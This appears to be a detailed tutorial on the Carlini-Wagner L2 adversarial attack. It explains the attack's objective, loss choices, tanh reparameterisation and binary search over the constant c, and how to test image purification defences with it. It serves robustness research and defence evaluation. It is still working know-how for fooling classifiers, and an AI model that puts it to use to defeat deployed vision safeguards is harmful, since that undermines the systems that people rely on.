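# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and its use against purification defences

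## What an adversarial example is and what a purifier does

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, or CW, is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that will make a neural network misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built it to test one particular defence and suggested that designers of later defences at least try it on their own work. Many did, including some who were designing purifiers, which clean an input before it reaches the classifier to try to remove whatever an attacker has added. A purifier may withstand CW because it is a good defence, or because the tester ran the attack badly or aimed it at the wrong part of the system. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how both the attack and the purifier work.

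### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Nearly all of this literature is about images. An image classifier turns pixels into class probabilities. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels enters as a list x of n = hw numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white, and a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. From these the network computes one score per class. The scores are the logits, Z(x), and can be any real numbers. A final step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities F(x), which are positive and add up to 1:

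F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class C(x) is the one with the highest probability, which also has the highest logit.

Three collections of labelled images come up often. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes MNIST as 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, so n is 784. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, at 32 by 32 pixels, so n is 3,072. ImageNet is much larger and has 1,000 classes. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes ImageNet images at 299 by 299 pixels, so n is 268,203.

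Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changing a correctly classified image x so slightly that a person hardly notices can make a network misclassify it. The altered image x' is an adversarial example, and δ = x' − x is the change. In their experiments, heavy random noise caused misclassification less often than far smaller adversarial changes did.

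In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t beforehand and succeeds only if C(x') = t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. The untargeted attack is easier, and a tester can always perform one by running the targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to x. Carlini and Wagner call this the best case. They also report an average case, with t drawn at random from the wrong classes, and a worst case, with t the hardest class to reach.

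### Measuring the size of a change

Three distances are in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose a picture has four pixels and δ = (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Then L0 is 2, L∞ is 0.4, and L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If all four pixels change by 0.25 instead, L0 rises to 4 and L∞ falls to 0.25, but L2 is still 0.5. So L2 measures the overall amount of change, whether it is concentrated in a few pixels or spread across the whole picture. Because L2 squares each change, one big change gives a larger L2 than many small ones with the same sum, so minimising L2 favours spreading the changes out.

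The L2 distortion an attack needs depends on the target class. With the objective that worked best on their MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed a mean distortion of 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

L2 distortions are not comparable across image sizes. Carlini and Wagner could make Inception v3 misclassify a picture by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, an invisible change of at most 1/255 per value. Over the image's 268,203 values, these changes can add up to an L2 distortion of about 2. On an MNIST digit, the same distortion can turn four black pixels fully white. Papers also define the measure differently. Szegedy and colleagues divided by the number of pixels before taking the root, which makes their MNIST figures 28 times smaller than the plain L2 distance.

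None of the three distances is a model of human vision, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can produce a large L2 distance, as Liu and Wei (2025) point out in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. A change can also be plainly visible without altering the content. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) altered product photos on a shop page by up to 64/255 per value, and two annotators sorted the products at least as accurately from the altered photos as from the clean ones. The distances still have a limited use in testing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that real attackers need not respect any such limit, but argue that a system that fails against small L2 or L∞ changes will almost certainly fail against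 real attackers too. Passing such a test does not show that a system is safe in use.

### Two questions an attack can answer

A tester can ask how small a change is enough to cause a mistake, or how much damage an attacker can do within a fixed limit ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write both down as averages over the images x with their correct labels y:

- Minimum distortion: the average of min ‖x' − x‖, taken over all x' that the model misclassifies.
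- Fixed budget: the average of max loss(F(x'), y), taken over all x' within distance ε of x.

CW is a minimum-distortion attack. The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the result back within the distortion limit if a step exceeds it.

Minimum distances contain more information than accuracy at a single limit. If d(x) is the smallest distance at which an attack on image x was found to succeed, then robust accuracy at any limit ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, where the 0 belongs to an image that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Accuracy is 80% with no attack, 40% at a limit of 0.6 and 20% at a limit of 1. A single PGD run at ε = 0.6 would estimate only the 40% figure. The other limits matter for ranking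 defences, because two defences' curves of accuracy against ε can cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied ε for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

### Szegedy's formulation

CW descends from the method in the 2013 paper, which set out to solve the minimum-distortion problem for a chosen target. Carlini and Wagner restate it this way:

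minimise ‖x' − x‖₂² subject to C(x') = t and x' ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The second condition only keeps x' a valid image. The difficulty lies in C(x') = t, which either holds or does not. An optimiser that improves x' by small steps learns nothing from it about which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a cost:

minimise c · ‖x' − x‖₂² + loss(x', t) subject to x' ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

A common choice for the loss is the cross-entropy, −log F(x')ₜ. It is large when the network gives the target class a low probability and falls towards 0 as that probability approaches 1, so an optimiser can follow its slope. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients. Their version can keep every variable between a lower and an upper limit.

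The number c weights the distance term against the loss term. If c is too large, x' barely moves and keeps its correct label, while if c is too small, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The method therefore tries a series of values of c and keeps the successful x' closest to the original image, which should come from near the largest c that still works. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, which looks like a slip because their c multiplies the distance.) CW keeps the overall plan, but it multiplies the loss by c instead of the distance and computes the loss from the logits.

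### What a result proves

Suppose the search finds a misclassified x' at an L2 distortion of 0.8. The smallest change that causes misclassification is then at most 0.8, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on x'. A change of 0.7 might also be enough. A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains this for robust accuracy.

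A failed attack gives no bound. Carlini and Wagner tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image, so the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed.

A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. This problem is NP-complete, which in practice has limited exact proofs to tiny networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) produced such proofs for an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They ran a version of CW adapted to L∞, then used a verification program to search for closer adversarial examples until it could prove that none remained. The verifier finished in 38 of 90 cases. In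 those cases, the distance CW found averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038.

That is close, which is some reassurance that the attack works on a plain network. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the smallest distortion an iterative attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The experiment covered L∞ and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) but not L2, and none of the networks had a purifier in front.

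### Purification

A purifier is a function P that takes an image and returns an image. It runs before the classifier, so the defended system outputs C(P(x')) instead of C(x'). Every input passes through the purifier because nobody knows in advance which ones an attacker has altered, so a purifier that removes useful detail also lowers accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training, the main alternative, changes the classifier itself by training it on adversarial examples, and *NADD* (2026) describes its weakness against new kinds of attack as largely unsolved. A purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, so the owner can add one to a model already in use, and many designs need no adversarial examples for training. Lin and colleagues now try putting purifiers in front of AI agents that read web pages as images.

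Purification is based on the idea that natural images occupy a minute part of the space of possible images. Almost any list of 784 random numbers, for example, looks like static rather than a handwritten digit. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes the natural part as a thin surface, or manifold, with adversarial examples just off it, where the classifier has had no training. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) describes regions of high and low probability instead, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) still divides purifiers into manifold-based and density-based ones. In both accounts, P should move an adversarial input back to where natural images lie, far enough to undo the attack but not so far that the picture changes its meaning. The evidence for this is mixed. Song and colleagues found that a model of clean images typically gave adversarial ones a probability several orders of magnitude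 lower, but random noise also pushed images into improbable regions and did much less harm to accuracy. Liu and Wei tested a purifier based on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CIFAR-10. The average L2 distance from the clean originals was 1.077 for the adversarial images and 3.641 after purification, and a measure of visual similarity also got worse. As a group, the purified images did resemble clean images more closely, so such a purifier may well return inputs to the natural region, but it does not recover the original picture.

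### What the attacker knows

A figure for a purifier's robustness means little unless readers know what the attacker knew. Three levels of attacker knowledge are enough for most purposes, and in all three the attacker has the classifier's weights. The definition of grey-box follows Carlini and Wagner (2017), *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Other names |
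|---|---|---|
| Purifier-blind | The classifier only; the attacker ignores the purifier or does not know of it | Zero-knowledge, oblivious, black-box |
| Grey-box | The classifier's weights and the purifier's design, but not the purifier's weights | Limited-knowledge |
| White-box | The whole system, except the random draws it makes when it runs | Perfect-knowledge |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) noted that papers use the same words for different attackers. An attacker who does not know about the defence is called "oblivious" or "black-box" in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) and "grey-box" in Lin and colleagues, so it is safer to check each paper's definition. The definition matters because a defence's accuracy can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. In Meng and Chen's own tests, accuracy on CW's adversarial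 examples was 80% against a grey-box attacker and 0% against a white-box one.

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. They consider resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, and not evidence of any further robustness. Lin and colleagues nonetheless focus mainly on that attacker, arguing that anyone who supplies content for a web page can prepare an attack on the openly available model behind the agent. Such an attacker is likely, but resisting one is weak evidence of robustness, because the protection lasts only until somebody finds out about the purifier. Lin and colleagues also run attacks through the defence. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a defender can still keep secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can extract by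 querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for every input meet both conditions, so even a white-box attacker is not allowed to see them.

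## Writing the attack as one function to minimise

The CW attack starts from the same problem as the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, and it also replaces the condition C(x + δ) = t with a function that an optimiser can minimise. Carlini and Wagner tried seven such functions and found that the choice greatly affected the result.

### From a condition to a penalty

Let f be a function that is zero or negative when the network classifies x' as t, and positive otherwise. The problem then becomes:

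minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to f(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The same images solve it as before. The gain is that f can fall from 5 to 4 while the predicted class stays the same, so a small step can count as progress. The limit f(x + δ) ≤ 0 is still hard to enforce directly. Pulling an image back inside a distance limit takes one line of arithmetic, but there is no such formula for pulling an image into the region that a network labels t. CW therefore moves f into the objective:

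minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here f penalises an image that is not yet misclassified, and the constant c > 0 is the penalty's weight. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a penalty method does not guarantee a solution that meets the original condition. If c is too small, the objective is lowest for an image that is nearly unchanged and still incurs the penalty. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that the best weight also varies by orders of magnitude between images and between models, so the attack has to search for c separately for each image.

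### The seven candidates

Most of the candidates use one of two margins. The probability margin, M_F = max{F(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − F(x')ₜ, is the highest probability among the other classes minus the target's. The logit margin, M_Z, is the same difference computed from logits. Both are negative when the target class scores highest. The notation (e)⁺ means max(e, 0), and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth version of it.

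Carlini and Wagner ran every candidate on 1,000 instances. For each instance they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 optimisation steps per value. The table gives their MNIST results for randomly chosen targets, with pixels kept in range by the method they eventually adopted. The formulas are as printed, and the means cover successful attacks only.

| Candidate | Formula | Mean L2 distortion | Success rate |
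|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −loss(x', t) + 1, with cross-entropy as the loss | 4.35 | 100% |
| f2 | (M_F)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3 | softplus(M_F) − log 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4 | (0.5 − F(x')ₜ)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5 | −log(2F(x')ₜ − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6 | (M_Z)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7 | softplus(M_Z) − log 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The printed signs of f1 and f5 look like mistakes. Cross-entropy falls as the target becomes more probable, so f1, printed as −loss + 1, rises, and minimising it would drive the image away from the target. In f5, 2F(x')ₜ − 2 is never positive, so its logarithm is undefined. An earlier version of the paper listed the functions for an untargeted attack, in terms of the correct class s. Its versions of f1, 1 minus the loss for s, and f5, −log(2 − 2F(x')ₛ), both make sense. Rewriting the list for a target class probably introduced the mistakes. The natural corrections are loss(x',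 t) − 1 for f1 and −log(2F(x')ₜ) for f5.

Even with these repairs, not every candidate meets the definition of f exactly. Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.4 and two other classes have 0.35 and 0.25. The network outputs the target class, so the attack has succeeded, but f4 is still 0.1 because it reaches zero only when the target's probability is at least 0.5. The repaired f5 has the same threshold. The margins f2 and f6 reach zero as soon as the target ties with the highest-scoring other class.

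Mean distortions are comparable only between attacks that succeeded on the same images. Among the four candidates that always succeeded, f6 has the lowest mean. f2's mean of 3.22 is lower, but it leaves out the 56% of instances on which f2 failed, and the ones it solved were probably easier. With the hardest target for each image, f2's mean falls to 2.93 while its success rate drops to 18%, whereas f6 succeeded every time with a mean of 6.03. Carlini and Wagner report the same ordering on CIFAR-10. They built the attack on f6, although f7 and f5 came close enough that a tester would lose little by using either.

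### Why losses on probabilities need an impossible c

Carlini and Wagner explain the poor results by how a network's outputs change between an image and an adversarial example. They followed the straight line between the two for the first 1,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit rose almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax turns a linear rise in the logit into an S-shaped curve in the probability, which is nearly flat at first and then steep around the point where the class changes.

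Suppose, for example, that there are two classes and that the logit margin falls linearly from 14 at the original image to 0 at a distance of r = 2, a drop of 7 per unit of distance. The squared distance r² pulls the image back towards the original with a slope of 2r, which rises from 0 at the start to 4 at the boundary.

With the logit margin as f, the forward pull is always 7c, so it exceeds the backward pull everywhere up to the boundary once c is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With f4, the forward pull is 7c · F(x')ₜ(1 − F(x')ₜ), which is tiny at the start because the target's probability is less than one in a million. At c = 0.57 the attack stalls about two millionths of a unit from where it began. Getting past the flat stretch requires a c of about 18,000, which makes the forward pull nearly 8,000 times the backward one near the boundary, where the curve is steep. The optimiser then moves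 wherever f falls fastest, and distance has almost no effect on its path. In a picture with hundreds of pixels, this can lead to an adversarial example far from the nearest one.

So no single c suits f4 for the whole run. This matches Carlini and Wagner's measurements, in which they searched for c between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ and found an average of 10⁶ for f4. The same arithmetic applies to f2 and f3, which also depend on differences between probabilities.

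Carlini and Wagner also apply this explanation to f1, but it fits less well there. The slope of the targeted cross-entropy −log F(x')ₜ with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − F(x')ₜ), which is close to −1 at the start, when the target has almost no probability. They report an average gradient for f1 of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which does not match this loss. The repaired f1 and f5 also differ only by a constant, so they should have scored about the same, but their means were 4.35 and 3.58. The function tested as f1 was probably not ordinary targeted cross-entropy, so its score is weak evidence against that loss.

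The case against cross-entropy is much stronger for untargeted attacks. In the paper's earlier, untargeted comparison, f1 had a mean distortion of 2.03 and f6 had 1.11. An untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss for the correct class, which has no upper limit, so moving further from x can keep raising it after the class has changed. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) add in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that this loss often starts near zero and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to find a suitable step size.

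Untargeted cross-entropy can also point the attack in the wrong direction, because it depends on all the wrong classes together, while a misclassification needs only one of them to overtake the correct class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by up to 0.8. Maximising cross-entropy gives the change (0, 0.8), which lowers the correct logit from 1 to 0.2 but leaves both others at 0, so the attack fails. Maximising the margin gives a change of about (0.57, 0.57), and the attack succeeds because the third logit is then 0.57 and the correct one 0.43.

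Working with logits also avoids a numerical problem, which is how CW broke defensive distillation. The distilled network's logits were far larger than the ordinary network's, with absolute values that added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8. After the softmax, the wrong classes had probabilities so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounded both them and the gradient to zero. The older L-BFGS attack failed because it had no gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked again with their logit-based objective, and that dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax would also have fixed the problem.

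That second repair suggests that the scale of the logits contributes to the problem as much as cross-entropy itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives a scaling factor that minimises the rounding error. The rescaled cross-entropy gave stronger attacks than the CW loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The logit margin is still a good default, but the use of cross-entropy is not enough reason to dismiss an attack's result.

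### A linear example

A two-pixel example that can be solved by hand shows how f6 and c interact. Both pixels start at 0.5, and the logit margin is assumed to be 1 − a · δ with a = (3, 4). The target logit starts 1 below the largest other logit, and the gap shrinks as δ moves in the direction of a. A tie counts as a success, so the attack needs a · δ ≥ 1.

The shortest δ that achieves this points along a. Since a has length 5, δ has length 1/5 = 0.2, so δ = (0.12, 0.16). As a check, 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

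The penalty version is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(1 − a · δ, 0)

Until the attack succeeds, the gradient is 2δ − ca. Setting it to zero gives δ = ca/2, which leaves a margin of 1 − 12.5c. At c = 0.04 the minimum is at δ = (0.06, 0.08), halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. At c = 0.08 the margin reaches zero and δ is (0.12, 0.16).

Raising c further does not change the solution, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and moving past it would only increase the distance term. Without the cut-off at zero, the solution would be δ = ca/2 for every c, and at c = 1 it would be (1.5, 2), far outside the range of valid pixels.

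### Asking for more than a bare misclassification

An adversarial example from f6 sits right on the boundary, where the target's logit barely matches the next one. The final attack has a parameter κ ≥ 0, the confidence, which lets the tester ask for a clearer lead:

f(x') = max(max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x')ₜ, −κ)

This is the margin loss. It falls until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, then stays at −κ. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main attacks. Testers raise κ when the example must still work after a further step, such as purification.

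In the linear example, κ = 1 requires a · δ ≥ 2. The best change is then (0.24, 0.32), and the smallest c that works is 0.16. The change has length 0.4, so requiring a lead of 1 doubles the distortion.

κ is in units of logits, so the same value can mean very different things on two networks. Multiply all the logits in the example by 100. The predicted classes are the same as before, and at κ = 0 the best δ still has length 0.2, although the smallest working c drops to 0.0008. But κ = 1 now needs a length of only 0.202 instead of 0.4. A statement that a defence withstood CW at κ = 20 therefore means little without some idea of how large the classifier's logits are.

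Some implementations add κ to the paper's loss function. Carlini's code for the attack, *l2_attack.py* (2016), uses max(0, other − target + κ), where "other" is the highest logit among the non-target classes. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a widely used software library, likewise defines a loss that is zero only when the target leads by at least κ. The added constant does not move the minimum, but the loss values printed by programs that use different forms may differ by cκ.

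The definition of success matters more, because Carlini's code subtracts κ from the target's logit before checking whether it is the highest. With κ = 1 and c = 0.12, the linear example gives δ = (0.18, 0.24) and a lead of 0.5. The network outputs the target class, but the code records a failure because the lead is less than κ. A failed run at high κ may therefore have produced valid adversarial examples along the way, so a tester who wants robust accuracy should also check the predicted class.

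For an untargeted attack, Rony and colleagues give the corresponding loss, with y as the original class:

f(x') = max(Z(x')ᵧ − max{Z(x')ᵢ : i ≠ y}, −κ)

A targeted run can serve the same purpose. Scionis and colleagues point out that when any wrong class will do, the target only guides the search, and a run that ends in some other wrong class still counts as a success.

### Keeping the pixels in range

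The remaining condition is that every pixel of x' stays between 0 and 1. The search itself must take these limits into account, because clipping the result afterwards can make the attack fail. Suppose the second pixel in the linear example starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5, so it can rise by only 0.1. Clipping the old solution gives δ = (0.12, 0.1), for which a · δ is only 0.76, and the attack fails. The best valid change is (0.2, 0.1), with a length of about 0.224, where a larger change to the first pixel compensates for the limit on the second.

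L-BFGS-B, the optimiser in earlier work, handles such limits itself. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use optimisers that do not, chiefly Adam, which sets its steps using running averages of past gradients. They compared three methods:

- Projected gradient descent takes a step and then clips every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The clipping changes the image but not Adam's running averages, so the next step starts from a point that does not match them.
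- Clipped gradient descent leaves x + δ free to go out of range and clips it only inside f. If a pixel reaches 1.3, f sees the value 1, and a small change to the pixel makes no difference to f. The slope is zero, and the search can get stuck there.
- A change of variables replaces each pixel by a function that cannot leave the range.

They chose the change of variables, which is:

x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

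The function tanh maps any real number to one between −1 and 1, so the optimiser can adjust w freely and x' still lies between 0 and 1. In the original linear example, the starting pixels of 0.5 correspond to w = (0, 0), and the solution (0.62, 0.66) corresponds to w of about (0.245, 0.332).

The complete CW L2 attack is then:

minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

with f as the margin loss above.

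The measurements support rejecting clipping but not projection. With f6 and random targets, the mean distortion was 3.47 for the change of variables, 4.11 for clipping and 3.41 for projection. For the hardest targets, projection also gave slightly lower distortion than the change of variables, at 5.89 against 6.03. All three methods always succeeded. Using projection instead of tanh therefore does not make an implementation of CW a weaker attack.

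The substitution has a weakness of its own. The slope of x' with respect to w is 2x'(1 − x'), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and shrinks to nothing at black and white. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as a smoothed form of clipping that eliminates the problem of getting stuck at the extremes, but it would be more accurate to say that it reduces the problem. A pixel that is exactly black corresponds to w = −∞ and could never move. Carlini's code avoids this by shrinking the pixel values very slightly before converting them, so that black counts as −0.9999995 instead of −1 and its w is arctanh(−0.9999995), or about −7.6. It can move from there, though it has some way to go before the change shows. This is worth knowing on MNIST, where much of each picture is black. (The code also scales pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1, which leaves all distances unchanged.)

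### Whether some c gives the right answer

Carlini and Wagner call the penalty problem equivalent to the constrained one, meaning that for some c > 0 the two problems have the same optimal solution. They do not prove this, and whether it is true depends on f.

Take κ = 0 and the margin loss, so that f is zero for every successful δ and positive for every other. Write D(δ) for the squared distortion and D* for its smallest value among successful changes. The best successful change has a total cost of D*, since its penalty is zero. It solves the penalty problem if no other δ costs less:

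D(δ) + c · f(δ) ≥ D* for every δ

Successful changes satisfy this automatically. For an unsuccessful change, f(δ) is positive, and rearranging gives:

c ≥ (D* − D(δ)) / f(δ)

A suitable c therefore exists if this ratio has a finite upper bound over all unsuccessful changes, and the smallest such bound is the smallest c that works. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, proves this result for penalties in general. At the smallest c, unsuccessful changes may tie with the best successful one, but for any larger c the two problems have the same solutions.

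In the linear example, D* is 0.04. The ratio is largest for changes that point along a, because any sideways movement adds distortion without reducing the margin. If we write such a change as s · (0.12, 0.16) with s below 1, then D is 0.04s², f is 1 − s, and the ratio is 0.04(1 − s²)/(1 − s) = 0.04(1 + s). As s approaches 1, the ratio approaches 0.08, the value the gradient gave, so the claim holds in this example.

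It fails if f flattens out at the boundary. Squaring the margin loss in the example changes the ratio to 0.04(1 + s)/(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1, so no c is large enough. The solution leaves a margin of about 0.04 at c = 1 and about 0.0004 at c = 100, but the margin never reaches zero. Dolgopolik shows that smooth penalties generally have this defect. Their slope vanishes at the edge of the successful region, where the distance term still pulls back towards x. The sharp corner in max(M_Z, 0) is therefore useful, even though smooth functions are usually easier to optimise.

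Many real networks are piecewise linear. Carlini and Wagner worked mainly with networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the other layers are also linear or take maxima, the logit margin consists of finitely many linear pieces. On each piece that touches the boundary, the margin rises in proportion to the distance from the part where it is zero, so the ratio stays finite near the best solution. Dolgopolik proves that on a closed and bounded set, such as the set of valid images, only the behaviour near the optimal solutions matters. The equivalence claim is therefore true of f6 for these networks. With smooth units, it could fail if the margin had zero slope at the nearest boundary point, though a large enough c would still bring the attack arbitrarily close to success.

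The cut-off at zero matters here too. Suppose an attacker has three options: no change, with D = 0 and a margin of 1; a small change, with D = 0.04 and a margin of 0; and a larger change, with D = 0.09 and a margin of −10. If the penalty is the margin without a cut-off, the totals are c, 0.04 and 0.09 − 10c. The small change has a lower total than no change only if c is above 0.04, and a lower total than the larger change only if c is below 0.005, so no value of c makes it the minimum. With the cut-off, the larger change's total is 0.09 for every c, and the small change has the lowest total whenever c exceeds 0.04.

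Szegedy and colleagues, whose loss had no cut-off, wrote that their method would be exact for convex losses and only approximate for neural networks. CW's cut-off removes one source of that error, but gradient descent may still never reach the true minimum of the sum. Making c very large does not move that minimum, but f then determines the first steps almost entirely, and the descent can end at an adversarial example far from the original input. In practice, the attack therefore searches for the smallest c that succeeds.

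## Running the optimisation and choosing the constant

The attack runs two loops. The inner loop minimises the objective over w at a fixed c. The outer loop then raises or lowers c, depending on whether the inner loop found an adversarial example.

### The algorithm

The steps below follow Carlini's code. The tester supplies an image x, a target t and a confidence κ, plus four settings: how many values of c to try (9 by default), how many iterations to run at each (10,000), the learning rate (0.01) and the first c (0.001).

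1. Set low = 0 and high = 10¹⁰. Leave the best result empty.
2. Set w so that ½(tanh(w) + 1) equals x, and clear Adam's running averages.
3. Compute x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1), its logits and the objective.
4. If the target's logit leads by κ and x' is closer to x than the best result so far, store x' as the best result.
5. Take one Adam step on w. Return to step 3 until the iterations run out.
6. If any x' at this c succeeded, lower high to c. Otherwise raise low to c.
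7. If any c has succeeded so far, set c to the midpoint of low and high. Otherwise multiply c by 10.
8. Return to step 2 until the values of c run out, then output the best result.

Every run starts again from the original image. The output is the successful adversarial image closest to the original, from any iteration at any c, so it need not come from the end of a run or from the smallest c. When the code attacks a batch of images together, each image has its own c and its own search bounds, low and high. The documentation for Foolbox, a widely used library of attacks, lists the same four default values.

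Carlini and Wagner chose Adam for its speed. They also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found equally good solutions but took much longer.

### Why the attack looks for the smallest working c

Carlini and Wagner ran the attack on their MNIST model with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1. However, values above 1 produced adversarial examples further from the original images, because the distance term has little effect on the first steps of gradient descent when c is large.

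In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distortion within 5% of the lowest found at any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. These percentages do not measure the gap to the true minimum distortion.

Binary search over c makes sense only if a larger c works whenever a smaller one does. A run can fail by chance at a c that should have worked, and the search then raises its lower bound to that value and never tries a smaller one again. Keeping the closest successful adversarial example from all the runs reduces the effect of such failures.

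### The search on the linear example

In the two-pixel example, the attack succeeds when c is at least 0.08. Below that, the objective is lowest at a point where the target's logit is still 1 − 12.5c short. With the default settings the search goes as follows:

| Run | c | Remaining margin | Result | Interval for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.9875 | Failure | Above 0.001 |
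| 2 | 0.01 | 0.875 | Failure | Above 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | Success | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.3125 | Failure | 0.055 to 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0775 | 0.0313 | Failure | 0.0775 to 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.08875 | 0 | Success | 0.0775 to 0.08875 |
| 7 | 0.083125 | 0 | Success | 0.0775 to 0.083125 |
| 8 | 0.0803125 | 0 | Success | 0.0775 to 0.0803125 |
| 9 | 0.07890625 | 0.0137 | Failure | 0.07890625 to 0.0803125 |

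The smallest successful c is 0.4% above the threshold. Run 3 had already found the smallest distortion, 0.2, so the last six runs did not improve the result here. Such runs are useful on real networks, where a large c leads the optimiser to a worse solution.

The table assumes that each run settles exactly at its minimum. A real run may differ, because the code counts a run as a success if any iteration crossed the boundary. In run 9 the minimum is 0.197 from the original image and the boundary is at 0.2, so the run would count as a success instead of a failure if Adam slightly overshot the minimum.

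### When c reaches the end of its range

Starting from 0.001, nine runs can take c up to 100,000 or down to about 0.000004. If the threshold is above that range, every run fails, and Carlini's code returns its initial array of zeros, which is a uniform mid-grey image on its pixel scale. The classifier will usually assign this image a different class from the original, so a careless tester could count the failed attack as a success with a huge distortion. It is safer to log which runs succeeded and look at a few output images.

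A threshold just inside the range causes a milder problem. If it is 1,100, the first seven runs fail, the eighth succeeds at 10,000 and the ninth succeeds at 5,500. The search ends at five times the threshold with no runs left to narrow it down. More runs or a larger first c would fix this. (With ten or more runs, the code uses the last one to repeat the smallest successful c, or to try 10¹⁰ if nothing has worked.)

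In the opposite case, all nine runs succeed and the last c is still too large. This can happen when the logits are very large. Starting with a smaller c fixes it.

### Iterations, learning rate and early stopping

Carlini and Wagner ran Adam for 10,000 iterations, although they found that 1,000 brought it within 95% of the optimum in 92% of cases. The defaults total 90,000 iterations per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. Rony and colleagues attributed CW's slowness to this search over c, which often needs thousands of iterations.

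Some libraries run far fewer iterations by default. Perceptron's *carlini wagner* module tries five values of c with 1,000 iterations each, or 5,000 in all. It starts from c = 0.01, so multiplying by 10 after each failure would only get it to 100. "CW with default settings" can therefore describe attacks that differ eighteenfold in iterations, so a paper should list the settings it used.

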